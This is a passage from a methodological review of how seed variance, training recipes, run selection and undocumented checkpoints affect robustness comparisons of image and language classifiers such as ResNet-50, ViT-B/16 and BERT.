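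Let $h$ be the network that one run produces. Its error on a single image, $\mathrm{err}_{x,y}(h)$, is 1 if it gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise. Its true error rate $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the average over the whole data distribution, and $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the average over a test set $S$ of $n$ images. Averaged over possible test sets, the variance between runs splits into two parts:

$$
\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h))\big]
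=\underbrace{\Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big)\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}(h))}_{\text{real differences}}
+\underbrace{\tfrac1n\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_{x,y}(h))\big]}_{\text{luck on individual images}}.
$$

Jordan calls $\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}(h))$ the distribution-wise variance. It's the variance between runs in true accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it. The luck does shrink as $n$ grows. Rearranging the equation gives an unbiased estimator of the distribution-wise variance from a single test set:

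$$
\hat\sigma_S^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S(h))-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_{x_i,y_i}(h))\right).
$$

To use it, a researcher trains many networks and records which images each one gets wrong. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs fail on image $i$, the variance for that image is $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. The sum of these variances, divided by $n^2$, is the variance the error rate would have across runs if errors on different images were independent. Any variance beyond that means that errors tend to occur together, as they would if some networks were better than others.

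Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. If errors on different test examples were independent, the standard deviation would have been 0.145 points. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in accuracy on the underlying data distribution.

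A simpler check led to the same conclusion. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by just 0.02 points.

Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s from scratch on ImageNet with identical settings, and their average accuracy was 71.0%. The last two columns of the table follow from the standard deviations if true accuracies have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. All values in the table are in percentage points.

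| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation | Average gap between two runs | Expected gap between best and worst of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.29 | 1.16 |

On ImageNet, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, and real differences between runs made up only about 8% of the variance. The runs differed more under distribution shift, with a distribution-wise variance on ImageNet-Sketch 57 times that on ImageNet. But the variance on ImageNet-V2, which imitates ImageNet's original collection procedure, was close to that on ImageNet.

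Underspecification predicts this pattern, since training on ordinary photographs does little to determine how a network labels a drawing. Jordan also connects it to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of a simple logistic regression model. Without pretraining, the outcome in that model depends more on the initial weights when the test data are unlike anything in the training set. Pretrained networks might therefore vary less on sketches than Jordan's did. The BERT runs are a reason for caution, because they shared their pretraining and their robustness still varied.

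Runs that did well on one shifted test set did not generally do better on the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, probably because both sets contain many sketches, but the figure was below 1% for every other pair of test sets. A checkpoint that does well on drawings is therefore no more likely than any other to do well on ObjectNet's unusual poses, and ordinary accuracy can't be used to identify the checkpoints that do well on shifted sets.

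### Picard's half-point range

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, reported what looks like a much larger effect on ordinary ImageNet accuracy. He fine-tuned three pretrained networks, two ResNet-50s and a Vision Transformer, with 50 seeds each. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.44, 0.37 and 0.46 percentage points, which he rounds to 0.5. He notes that researchers have published improvements of that size at selective conferences.

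The two sets of results are compatible. Picard's standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.11 points, close to the 0.118 that Jordan observed before removing the variation due to the finite test set. The best and worst of 50 draws from a normal distribution are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 0.10 points gives a range of about 0.45. The range also grows with the number of seeds, and Picard's 10,000 short runs on CIFAR-10 spanned 1.82 points with a standard deviation of only 0.23.

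Picard's range shows how much a researcher could raise a published score by trying 50 seeds and reporting the best. Jordan's estimate implies that almost none of that gain would carry over to new photographs of the same kind, at least for networks like his ResNet-18s.

Picard and Jordan disagree about whether some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Picard concludes that they are, because his CIFAR-10 scores stayed equally spread out after accuracy had stopped rising. But luck on the test set would also keep the scores spread out, and Jordan's split test found almost no lasting advantage in fully trained networks. Jordan did find real differences after short training, with a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.52 points after four passes over the data. Picard's CIFAR-10 runs took a minute at most, so some of the differences he saw may have been real.

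Picard did not test on shifted data, so the half-point range and the standard deviations behind it do not measure how much accuracy on such data varies between seeds. He also thinks his ImageNet experiment understates the variation, because every run of a given network started from the same pretrained weights. Only the new final layer and the composition of the batches depended on the seed.

### The recipe affects the spread

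The spread measured for one training recipe may not apply to another. When Jordan doubled the learning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance increased fivefold. Training without augmentation and training on a fifth of the data both lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance.

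The pretrained checkpoint can matter even more. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on only 3,668 sentence pairs and tested them without distribution shift. For BERT-base, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.21 points, and most of the variation in test scores came from the finite sample of test examples. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, about 100 times the variance, and test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs. A second fine-tuning run of BERT-large could easily give a result several points away from the one a paper reports.

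Publishing the seed is of limited help. On CIFAR-10, Jordan controlled the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separately. In long training runs, varying only the initial weights gave almost the same spread as varying all three, 0.158 points compared with 0.160. Jordan then kept every random choice fixed and multiplied one weight by 1.001 early in training. The altered network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with entirely different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

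Rerunning a training recipe with the original seed reproduces the original network only if the arithmetic is identical. On other hardware or a newer software version, the same seed probably acts like a new one. The checkpoint file is then the only way to get the original network.

### Fine-tuning runs that split into two groups

A standard deviation is a good summary when most runs cluster around the average, but some training recipes produce two separate groups of runs. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found this with CLIP, a family of image models trained to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned CLIP checkpoints to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical, using four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of real objects. They fine-tuned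 each model on one kind and tested it on the other three.

A CLIP Vision Transformer fine-tuned on squiggles did best, with median accuracies across five seeds of 97.7%, 99.1% and 96.7% on the three unfamiliar kinds of image. Four of the seeds did very well on all three kinds, mostly reaching nearly 100%, but one did much worse on all three, which the medians don't show. The runner-up, a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, did well with three seeds and worse with the other two.

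Tartaglini and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on the familiar kind of object, as most researchers would. CLIP models scored close to 100% on that test, so their scores could barely distinguish a general solution from a narrow one.

They attribute the split to the order of the training examples, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. But they also added a new linear classifier to each model, and such a layer normally starts from random weights. Their explanation assumes that those weights were also the same in every run. McCoy and colleagues let both the example order and the classifier's initial weights vary, so their experiment can't separate the two causes either.

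No other combination of model and training objects split this way on all three unfamiliar kinds, though some did on one or two. Five runs are too few to estimate how common the failures are, because one bad run in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to about 70%.

A split of this kind is one possible explanation for the ViT-L/16 outlier in the digit test by Pinto and colleagues.

### Certified robustness in ten small networks

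Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report the largest seed effect on robustness to small perturbations. They measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ changes the network's prediction. This share is a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack such as AutoAttack gives an upper bound.

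Ten four-layer ResNets trained on MNIST with different seeds had almost identical accuracies, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At $\varepsilon=0.007$, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the 100 test images tried for each network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

Although 100 images is a small sample, test-set luck can't explain a spread that large, so the ten networks really do differ in how many images the verifier can certify. Even if each image had a 50% chance of being certified, the luck term in Jordan's equation would contribute a standard deviation of at most about five points. Le and Cao also compared the networks on two halves of 50 images each, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 98.6%.

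It is less clear how much the networks differ in robustness, because the certification rate falls steeply around this perturbation size. The average was 81.6% at $\varepsilon=0.006$ and 22.3% at 0.008, a loss of roughly 30 points for each extra 0.001. A network that could tolerate perturbations one-seventh larger than another's would therefore score about 30 points higher at 0.007. Measured by the perturbation size a network can withstand, the standard deviation may be only around 14%, which is still a real seed effect but a much less alarming one.

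The networks' accuracies are nearly tied partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The networks may therefore have had different amounts of training. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so an image without a certificate might be vulnerable or might only be hard to prove safe.

Le and Cao compare their spread with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. They argue that such improvements are unconvincing without confidence intervals. Asking for intervals is reasonable, but they trained their own networks with nothing in the loss to encourage robustness, and networks trained for certification may vary much less. Le and Cao describe their work as preliminary.

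Effects were smaller in a second experiment, where the standard deviation across ten networks that detected frost in images of Mars ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on $\varepsilon$. It was about five or six points for most perturbation sizes, and chance on 100 images could explain much of that. The correlation between the two halves fell as low as 31.1%, which Le and Cao take as evidence that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new images. With only ten networks, however, that correlation is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

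### When one checkpoint can stand for its recipe

A single checkpoint can show what a training recipe is able to produce. For example, if one CLIP model recognizes sameness in objects of unfamiliar kinds, the recipe can produce models with that ability. Showing what the recipe usually produces requires evidence from other runs, since Jordan's estimator requires a variance across runs.

Jordan's ResNet-18s provide some evidence of how much accuracy under natural shifts varies between seeds. If another recipe behaves like theirs, about 95% of its runs will have a true accuracy within 0.5 points of the recipe's average on ImageNet-Sketch, and within 0.4 points on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. One fully trained checkpoint can then represent its recipe when the claimed difference is many points, but not when a ranking depends on a few tenths of a point. Applying these figures to other recipes is an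 extrapolation, since most checkpoints researchers compare today are far larger than a ResNet-18. Jordan also didn't test ImageNet-A, image corruptions or attacks.

One checkpoint poorly represents runs with other seeds when a test isolates a single behavior that the training data don't determine, as the doctor-and-lawyer sentences do. It is also a poor guide when the score lies on a steep part of a curve, where a small change in the network moves many inputs across the threshold at once. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is another reason for caution, especially with a model as unstable as BERT-large.

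Fine-tuning often takes little enough compute that it can be repeated with different seeds to check how much the results vary. This check does not measure variation from pretraining, which all the BERT, CLIP and ImageNet fine-tuning experiments above held fixed. It can also miss an occasional failure. If each run has a one in five chance of going wrong, one run will look fine 80% of the time, five runs will all look fine 33% of the time, and ten runs will all look fine 11% of the time.

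## What is lost when the training or fine-tuning recipe is not reported?

A researcher can repeat someone's fine-tuning with new seeds only if the original settings are public. Otherwise the new run differs in both seed and recipe, and nobody can tell which changed the robustness. The recipe usually has the larger effect. Changing the seed moved the scores of Jordan's ResNet-18s by a few tenths of a point on natural shifts, whereas five public checkpoints of a single Vision Transformer range from 15% to 47% on ImageNet-A. Without the recipes, the differences between those scores can't be explained, even if each score is correct.

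### What the weights reveal

A checkpoint stores the values that training arrived at and very little about how it got there.

| Part of the recipe | What the file can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The number of classes, if nobody has replaced the classifier (21,843 outputs suggest ImageNet-21k) |
| Augmentation | Nothing directly |
| Loss | Often enough for a good guess, from the level of the output scores |
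| Optimizer, learning rate, weight decay | Nothing, unless the developer left the training state in the file |
| Length of training | The number of steps, in many PyTorch networks with batch normalization |
| Resolution | The last training resolution, for many Vision Transformers |
| Weight averaging | Nothing directly |
| Stopping rule | Nothing |
| Selection among runs | Nothing |

A checkpoint's class scores can indicate which loss it was trained with. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so in a 1,000-class model it pushes the scores of the 999 wrong classes well below zero. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't require this because it depends only on the differences between scores. The training resolution can be worked out for Vision Transformers that store a learned vector for each patch position. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 positions mean a 224-pixel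 image and 576 mean a 384-pixel one. This doesn't work for a ResNet, which has no such vectors and accepts images of almost any size.

PyTorch's batch normalization layers normally count the training batches they have processed and save the count with the weights, but this count doesn't give the number of passes over the data. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists two ResNet-50 recipes that both take about 375,000 steps and so would produce the same count. One makes 600 passes over ImageNet in batches of 2,048 images and reaches 80.4% accuracy, while the other makes 300 passes in batches of 1,024 and reaches 78.4%.

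A model's behaviour can also hint at its training recipe. Wightman and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained at 224 pixels became more accurate when tested on larger images, while one trained at 160 pixels did not improve at test resolutions above 224. Someone with an undocumented ResNet could use a similar test to guess its training resolution, though other parts of the recipe might affect the result.

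### Several ResNet-50s

The ResNet-50 is useful for isolating the effect of the training recipe because many groups have trained it without changing its design. Wightman and colleagues found previously published ImageNet accuracies between 75.2% and 79.5% for this architecture. They developed three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, that differ mainly in length and regularization. All three use binary cross-entropy and heavy augmentation, including Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images into one. torchvision's original checkpoint was trained with a much simpler recipe of 90 passes over the data and has an accuracy of 76.1%.

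The table compares the three newer recipes on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues publish the line that they fitted to ordinary models for this pair of test sets,

$$
\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{V2}})=0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}})-0.4896,
$$

which gives the predicted accuracies in the fifth column. The last column is the effective robustness in points.

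| Recipe | Passes and training resolution | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted V2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 600 at 224 pixels | 80.4% | 68.7% | 69.3% | −0.6 |
| A2 | 300 at 224 pixels | 79.8% | 67.9% | 68.5% | −0.6 |
| A3 | 100 at 160 pixels | 78.1% | 66.1% | 66.4% | −0.3 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises by 2.6 points from A3 to A1, slightly less than the line predicts. The longer recipes made the network better at recognizing photographs in general but no more robust to this shift. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and the small negative values could easily be zero.

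If a study reported only "ResNet-50, 68.7% on ImageNet-V2", readers might compare that score with another architecture's 66%, even though a ResNet-50 trained with A3 also scores about 66%. Changing only the learning rate in A2, from 0.002 to 0.005, also raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.24% to 79.85%, a gain 16 times as large as the standard deviation between seeds.

A recipe that works well for one architecture may work poorly for another. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for the ResNet-50 (A2) and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of about the same size (T2), then trained both networks with both recipes. The ResNet-50 is the more accurate network on ImageNet when both use A2 (79.9% to 79.6%), but DeiT-S is more accurate when both use T2 (80.4% to 79.2%). A2 gives the ResNet-50 a 0.7-point gain over T2 on ImageNet but no gain on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2,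 where it scores 67.9% with either recipe.

torchvision's second set of ResNet-50 weights is another example. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes a new recipe for the unchanged architecture, trained from scratch on ImageNet with no external data. Since the old and new files share a design and a dataset, any real difference in their robustness has to come from the rest of the recipe or from the seed.

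### Why the original ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a misleading test for comparing ResNet-50 recipes. According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, its creators kept only images that ResNet-50 models fail to classify, so a model used as the filter must score zero. The notes in *Validation and Benchmark Results* list a typical ResNet-50 at 0%, below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes.

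Suppose two networks are equally good at classifying difficult photographs. If a test set keeps only the images that one of them gets wrong, that network scores zero and looks far worse than the other. A ResNet-50 trained with a recipe similar to the filtering network's makes many of the same mistakes, so it also scores close to zero. A checkpoint from a different recipe gets some of the images right simply because its mistakes are different.

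The original ResNet-50's low score therefore does not show how much a newer recipe improves robustness. Comparing two models that were not used for the filtering is fairer, although a model that makes errors similar to those of the filtering model will still be at a disadvantage. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are better suited to comparing an old ResNet-50 with a new one.

### Pretraining data and augmentation

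The effect of recipes on larger shifts is easier to see in a Vision Transformer. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested five public versions of ViT-B/16. All five were trained last on ImageNet-1k, but their earlier training differed. "AugReg" is a package of augmentation and regularization for Vision Transformers. LAION-2B contains about two billion captioned web images, and OpenAI's dataset contains 400 million examples and is private. The table shows accuracy in percent.

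| Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 79.2 | 66.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 25.7 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 81.8 | 71.4 | 47.3 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 84.5 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 39.1 | 66.5 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 85.3 | 75.7 | 65.9 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 62.6 |
| LAION-2B | 85.5 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 55.4 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 63.0 |

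The first and third rows share an augmentation package but differ in pretraining data. The larger dataset comes with gains of 5.3 points on ImageNet, 15.2 on ImageNet-Sketch and 28.2 on ImageNet-A. The second and third rows share a dataset, and AugReg comes with gains of 2.7 points on ImageNet, 7.4 on ImageNet-Sketch and 11.2 on ImageNet-A. Both effects are many times larger than any variation across Jordan's seeds on natural shifts. Neither comparison cleanly isolates the effect of data or augmentation, because developers who change one of these normally adjust other settings as well.

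The checkpoints in the last two rows differ by only 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on ImageNet-V2, but the OpenAI version scores 8.4 points higher on ObjectNet and 4.5 lower on ImageNet-Sketch. Someone who knew only the architecture and the ordinary accuracy would expect the two checkpoints to be interchangeable.

Scores on corrupted images are especially hard to interpret without knowing which augmentations were used in training. The ImageNet-21k version with AugReg has the highest score on ImageNet-C, 66.5%, although the OpenAI and LAION-2B versions beat it on almost every other test. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between training and testing, since AugReg includes some of the alterations in ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness and contrast. If the augmentation were unreported, a reader would probably take the score as evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

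The table can also be compared with the oddly low ViT-B/16 scores in the study by Pinto and colleagues. The training history they give fits the second and third rows, but those two checkpoints score 35.8% and 43.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, while theirs scores about 18%. Both are also several points more accurate than theirs on ImageNet.

### The stopping point

Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose and then fell during fine-tuning, but only in pretrained models. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point in training. In pretrained models, the peak grew with the size and diversity of the pretraining set. Fine-tuning on difficult examples also raised the peak, but lowered the final accuracy.

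The same rise and fall appeared with different learning rates, loss functions and optimizers, and whether training updated the whole network or only its last layer. This is consistent with the large effect of the learning rate in the ResNet-50 experiments, because a better learning rate can raise ordinary and shifted accuracy together, which moves a model along the fitted line without lifting it above the line.

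An extra stage of training can also change measured robustness. Andreassen and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with versions that were then also trained on ImageNet-1k, fine-tuning both on CIFAR-10. The extra stage lowered peak effective robustness by about one point on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same task. If a model page mentions only ImageNet-21k, readers can't tell which version they are using.

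They tried several ways to keep the robustness that fine-tuning removes. One was to mix images from the pretraining set into the fine-tuning data to preserve accuracy on the original task. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. With the mixed data, it kept 63% but ended with no more effective robustness than before. Forgetting the original task therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the loss of robustness.

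The final checkpoint was the better classifier on both kinds of image, so these results don't imply that developers should stop early. But the stopping point matters when a study uses effective robustness to compare two pretraining methods. If one developer stopped after a few passes and another trained to convergence, the first model could lie further above the line even if both started from the same weights. The step counter, if there is one, shows when training ended but not where the peak was.

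### Fine-tuning on a new task

Hwang and colleagues looked at what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished ImageNet model again on a specialized dataset. They used eight test sets related to ImageNet: the six shifted sets in the table above plus one of cartoons and one of drawings, both computed from ordinary images. They fine-tuned a model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with each set in turn. If $A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning and $A^{(j)}_i$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement is

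$$
\mathrm{RI}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A^{(j)}_i-A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}\right),\qquad n=8.
$$

In one worked example, fine-tuning the ImageNet-1k version of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 28% to 47% and on ImageNet-A from 15% to 21%. Accuracy fell from 56% to 52% on ImageNet-C and from 66% to 61% on cartoon images. On average, accuracy rose by about four points. More often, though, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the other sets. The model also lost more accuracy on ImageNet itself when the fine-tuning dataset was farther from ImageNet, as measured by a distance between datasets.

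Hwang and colleagues' most surprising finding is that the checkpoint pretrained on LAION-2B, the richest of the pretraining sets, was among the best before fine-tuning but the least robust afterwards. They conclude that the strongest starting model isn't always the best choice, especially if the new dataset is small. That may be true, but they fine-tuned every model for 10 passes with the same main learning rate, 0.005, which could have been too high for this one. The LAION-2B model did best when they trained only its last layer, which fits either explanation. A learning-rate search for each checkpoint would help to distinguish them.

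For most of the other models, the best method included weight averaging. Hwang and colleagues averaged the parameters of the original checkpoint with those of three fine-tuned copies, two of which had a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Another method they tested, WiSE-FT, uses a weighted average of two networks,

$$
\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{fine}},
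$$

and earlier work had found that it makes fine-tuned CLIP models more robust if $\alpha$ is well chosen. The average has the same size and format as an ordinary checkpoint. If a developer doesn't mention the averaging, someone who repeats the fine-tuning exactly will get $\theta_{\mathrm{fine}}$ and may wonder why it is less robust than the published file.

### Fine-tuning against attacks

The recipe has its largest measured effects in adversarial fine-tuning, where the network trains on images that an attack has altered. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with every combination of two losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six small datasets, producing 1,440 models. They tested each model on clean images, on computed corruptions, and under AutoAttack with three measures of perturbation size.

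One of the losses is cross-entropy on the attacked images. The other, TRADES, combines accuracy on the clean image $x$ with a penalty for changing the prediction on its attacked version $x'$:

$$
\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).
$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the network gives both images the same class probabilities. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with the size of the network.

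Heuillet and colleagues compare the procedures by adding up a model's accuracies over the six datasets and five kinds of test. Dividing the sum by 30 turns it into an average accuracy. The best combination for each procedure then compares as follows:

| Procedure | Best average accuracy | Best rank of a network pretrained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 50 passes | 66% | 9th of 80 |
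| Whole network, 5 passes | 41% | 1st of 80 |
| Last layer only, 50 passes | 43% | 1st of 80 |

Training the whole network for 50 passes instead of five raises the best result by about 25 points. It also changes which pretraining looks best, which matters more for comparing checkpoints. Networks already trained against attacks took the top three places in both procedures that used less compute, but a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining came first after 50 passes. Two papers could therefore start from the same public checkpoints and reach different conclusions about whether robust pretraining helps, each correct for its own experiments. If neither reported the length of fine-tuning, readers could not reconcile the results.

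Heuillet and colleagues' finding about changing the loss between pretraining and fine-tuning is less secure. On five of the six datasets, the best network with robust pretraining had used a different loss in each phase, and they report a p-value of 0.041. But the five robustly pretrained networks had all used the same loss in pretraining, so half of their fine-tuned versions switched losses. If switching made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least five of the six best networks had switched. The average scores of the versions that switched and those that didn't also did not differ significantly.

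The study covers small training sets and networks of up to 90 million parameters, so the 25-point gap may not apply elsewhere. Heuillet and colleagues published the best settings they found for every combination, so others can repeat any of the runs with new seeds.

### Choosing among runs

Developers who train several models usually release the best one. This inflates its score even if the recipe never changes. Suppose $k$ runs of one recipe are equally good, so that their scores on some test set differ only by luck, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the winner is

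$$
\mathbb E\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]=\mu+c_k\,\sigma,
\qquad c_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,
$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The factor $c_k$ is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe using 100 seeds. ImageNet accuracy had a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the formula predicts a best score of 79.97%, and the actual best was 79.98%. With five runs, the formula predicts a best score only 0.12 points above the mean.

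The bias also arises when nobody compares seeds. Wightman and colleagues used seed 0 throughout development and chose settings such as the learning rate partly by how well that seed did on ImageNet. Their reference checkpoint for A2 scores 79.85% on ImageNet, 0.13 points above the average of the other 100 seeds. On ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs, it scores 67.90%, slightly below the average of 67.99%. One would expect this if the search had favoured settings that happened to suit one seed on one set of images. But one seed could also be above average by chance, so the example doesn't prove that the search caused the difference. Wightman and colleagues reported the discrepancy themselves, which few developers could do because few train 100 copies.

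How much a selected checkpoint benefits from luck depends on the test. On ImageNet, Jordan's estimates imply that the best of five runs would score 0.14 points above average, but its true accuracy would be only about 0.01 points higher. Choosing a checkpoint by ImageNet accuracy therefore barely improves robustness, and exaggerates the drop on a shifted test set by only about a tenth of a point.

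Choosing the best of several fine-tuning runs matters much more when the random seed has a large effect on the score. Across the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on HANS's shared-word examples had a standard deviation of 12 points. A developer who fine-tuned five models and released the one that scored best on those examples could expect it to be about 14 points above the recipe's average. The released model would be better at that task, so the score would describe it accurately. But anyone who followed the same recipe once would probably get a much worse model, and might conclude that the original result was an error.

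The number of tuning trials can also differ between the models in a comparison. Heuillet and colleagues tuned their networks within a total compute budget instead of giving each the same number of trials, so networks that need less compute to train may have had more chances to find good settings. The large networks still performed best, so this probably didn't cause the result. Readers could not have judged that if the paper hadn't described the tuning.

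### What model pages record

Documentation varies even within timm. The Hugging Face card for the A1 checkpoint, `resnet50.a1_in1k`, lists the recipe, optimizer, loss, learning-rate schedule, and training and test resolutions (224 and 288 pixels). The paper describing the recipe supplies most of the remaining settings and reports seed 0 for all experiments outside its seed study. Together, they provide nearly everything needed to train a second copy. The card for timm's own ViT-B/16, by contrast, omits the fine-tuning settings.

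timm also publishes metadata files that record each model's pretraining dataset and general technique, such as distillation. In *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the maintainer writes that he would like to add augmentation and regularization but expects that information to be hard to collect consistently. Many of the weights came from other groups, so he can only pass on what those groups disclosed. Without augmentation in the metadata, a researcher can't sort the library's models into those that trained on brightness changes and those that did not, which is what a fair reading of their ImageNet-C scores requires.

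### Claims that don't need the recipe

A missing recipe doesn't weaken claims about the checkpoint itself. Someone choosing between the OpenAI and LAION-2B versions of ViT-B/16 for photographs like those in ObjectNet can rely on the scores of 50.7% and 42.3%. They don't need to know the learning rate that produced each model, or how many runs were discarded, provided that nobody used ObjectNet to choose among the runs. A model can also be criticized without its recipe, because an attack that breaks the checkpoint works however the developer trained it.

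Even someone who cares about only one checkpoint needs to know what data and augmentation were used to train it, because either may overlap with the test. Hwang and colleagues note that large web collections are often uncurated and may contain parts of ImageNet. If a model was trained on some of the test images, or on the same corruptions, its score on that test will be accurate, but it may still do worse on new images of the same kind.

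## Can off-the-shelf checkpoints show that one architecture is more robust than another?

Suppose a Vision Transformer from a library beats a CNN on ImageNet-Sketch. If the Transformer was also trained with more data, heavier augmentation and a longer schedule, the gap could come from any of these or from the architecture. Architecture and training are confounded, meaning that they change together and the comparison can't separate their effects. A bigger test set or extra seeds wouldn't help, because each architecture would still be paired with the same training recipe. Researchers can either retrain the networks under matched recipes or test many public checkpoints and adjust for their differences statistically.

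### How a ranking can reverse

The numbers in this table are invented. They give accuracy in percent on a shifted test set for two architectures, each trained with an older and a newer recipe.

| | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 60 | 70 |
| Transformer | 55 | 66 |

If the library holds only the CNN with the older recipe and the Transformer with the newer one, the Transformer leads by 6 points. Yet the CNN is ahead whenever the recipes match, by 5 points with the older and 4 with the newer. If $Y(a,r)$ is the score of architecture $a$ under recipe $r$, the library's gap splits into two parts:

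$$
Y(T,\text{new})-Y(C,\text{old})=\underbrace{\big[Y(T,\text{new})-Y(C,\text{new})\big]}_{\text{architecture: }-4}+\underbrace{\big[Y(C,\text{new})-Y(C,\text{old})\big]}_{\text{recipe: }+10}.
$$

An evaluator who downloads the two checkpoints can measure only the total difference in robustness between them. Separating the effect of the architecture from the effect of the training recipe requires the CNN trained with the newer recipe, which nobody uploaded.

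### Matching the training

Bai and colleagues trained their own networks for *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with about 22 million. After 100 passes over ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. ResNet-50's default recipe used the optimizer SGD and almost no regularization, while DeiT-S's used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations (RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix). The researchers then changed ResNet-50 step by step to see which robustness gaps would close.

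Training ResNet-50 with the same three augmentations closed its gap with DeiT-S under patch attacks, in which textured patches cover up to 10% of the image. The original ResNet-50 labelled only 19.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S. The three augmentations raised ResNet-50 to 48.6%, and CutMix alone raised it to 49.1%. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, so it resembles the attack. Someone who downloaded the two original networks would have measured a 28-point advantage for the Transformer, but that advantage came from augmentation.

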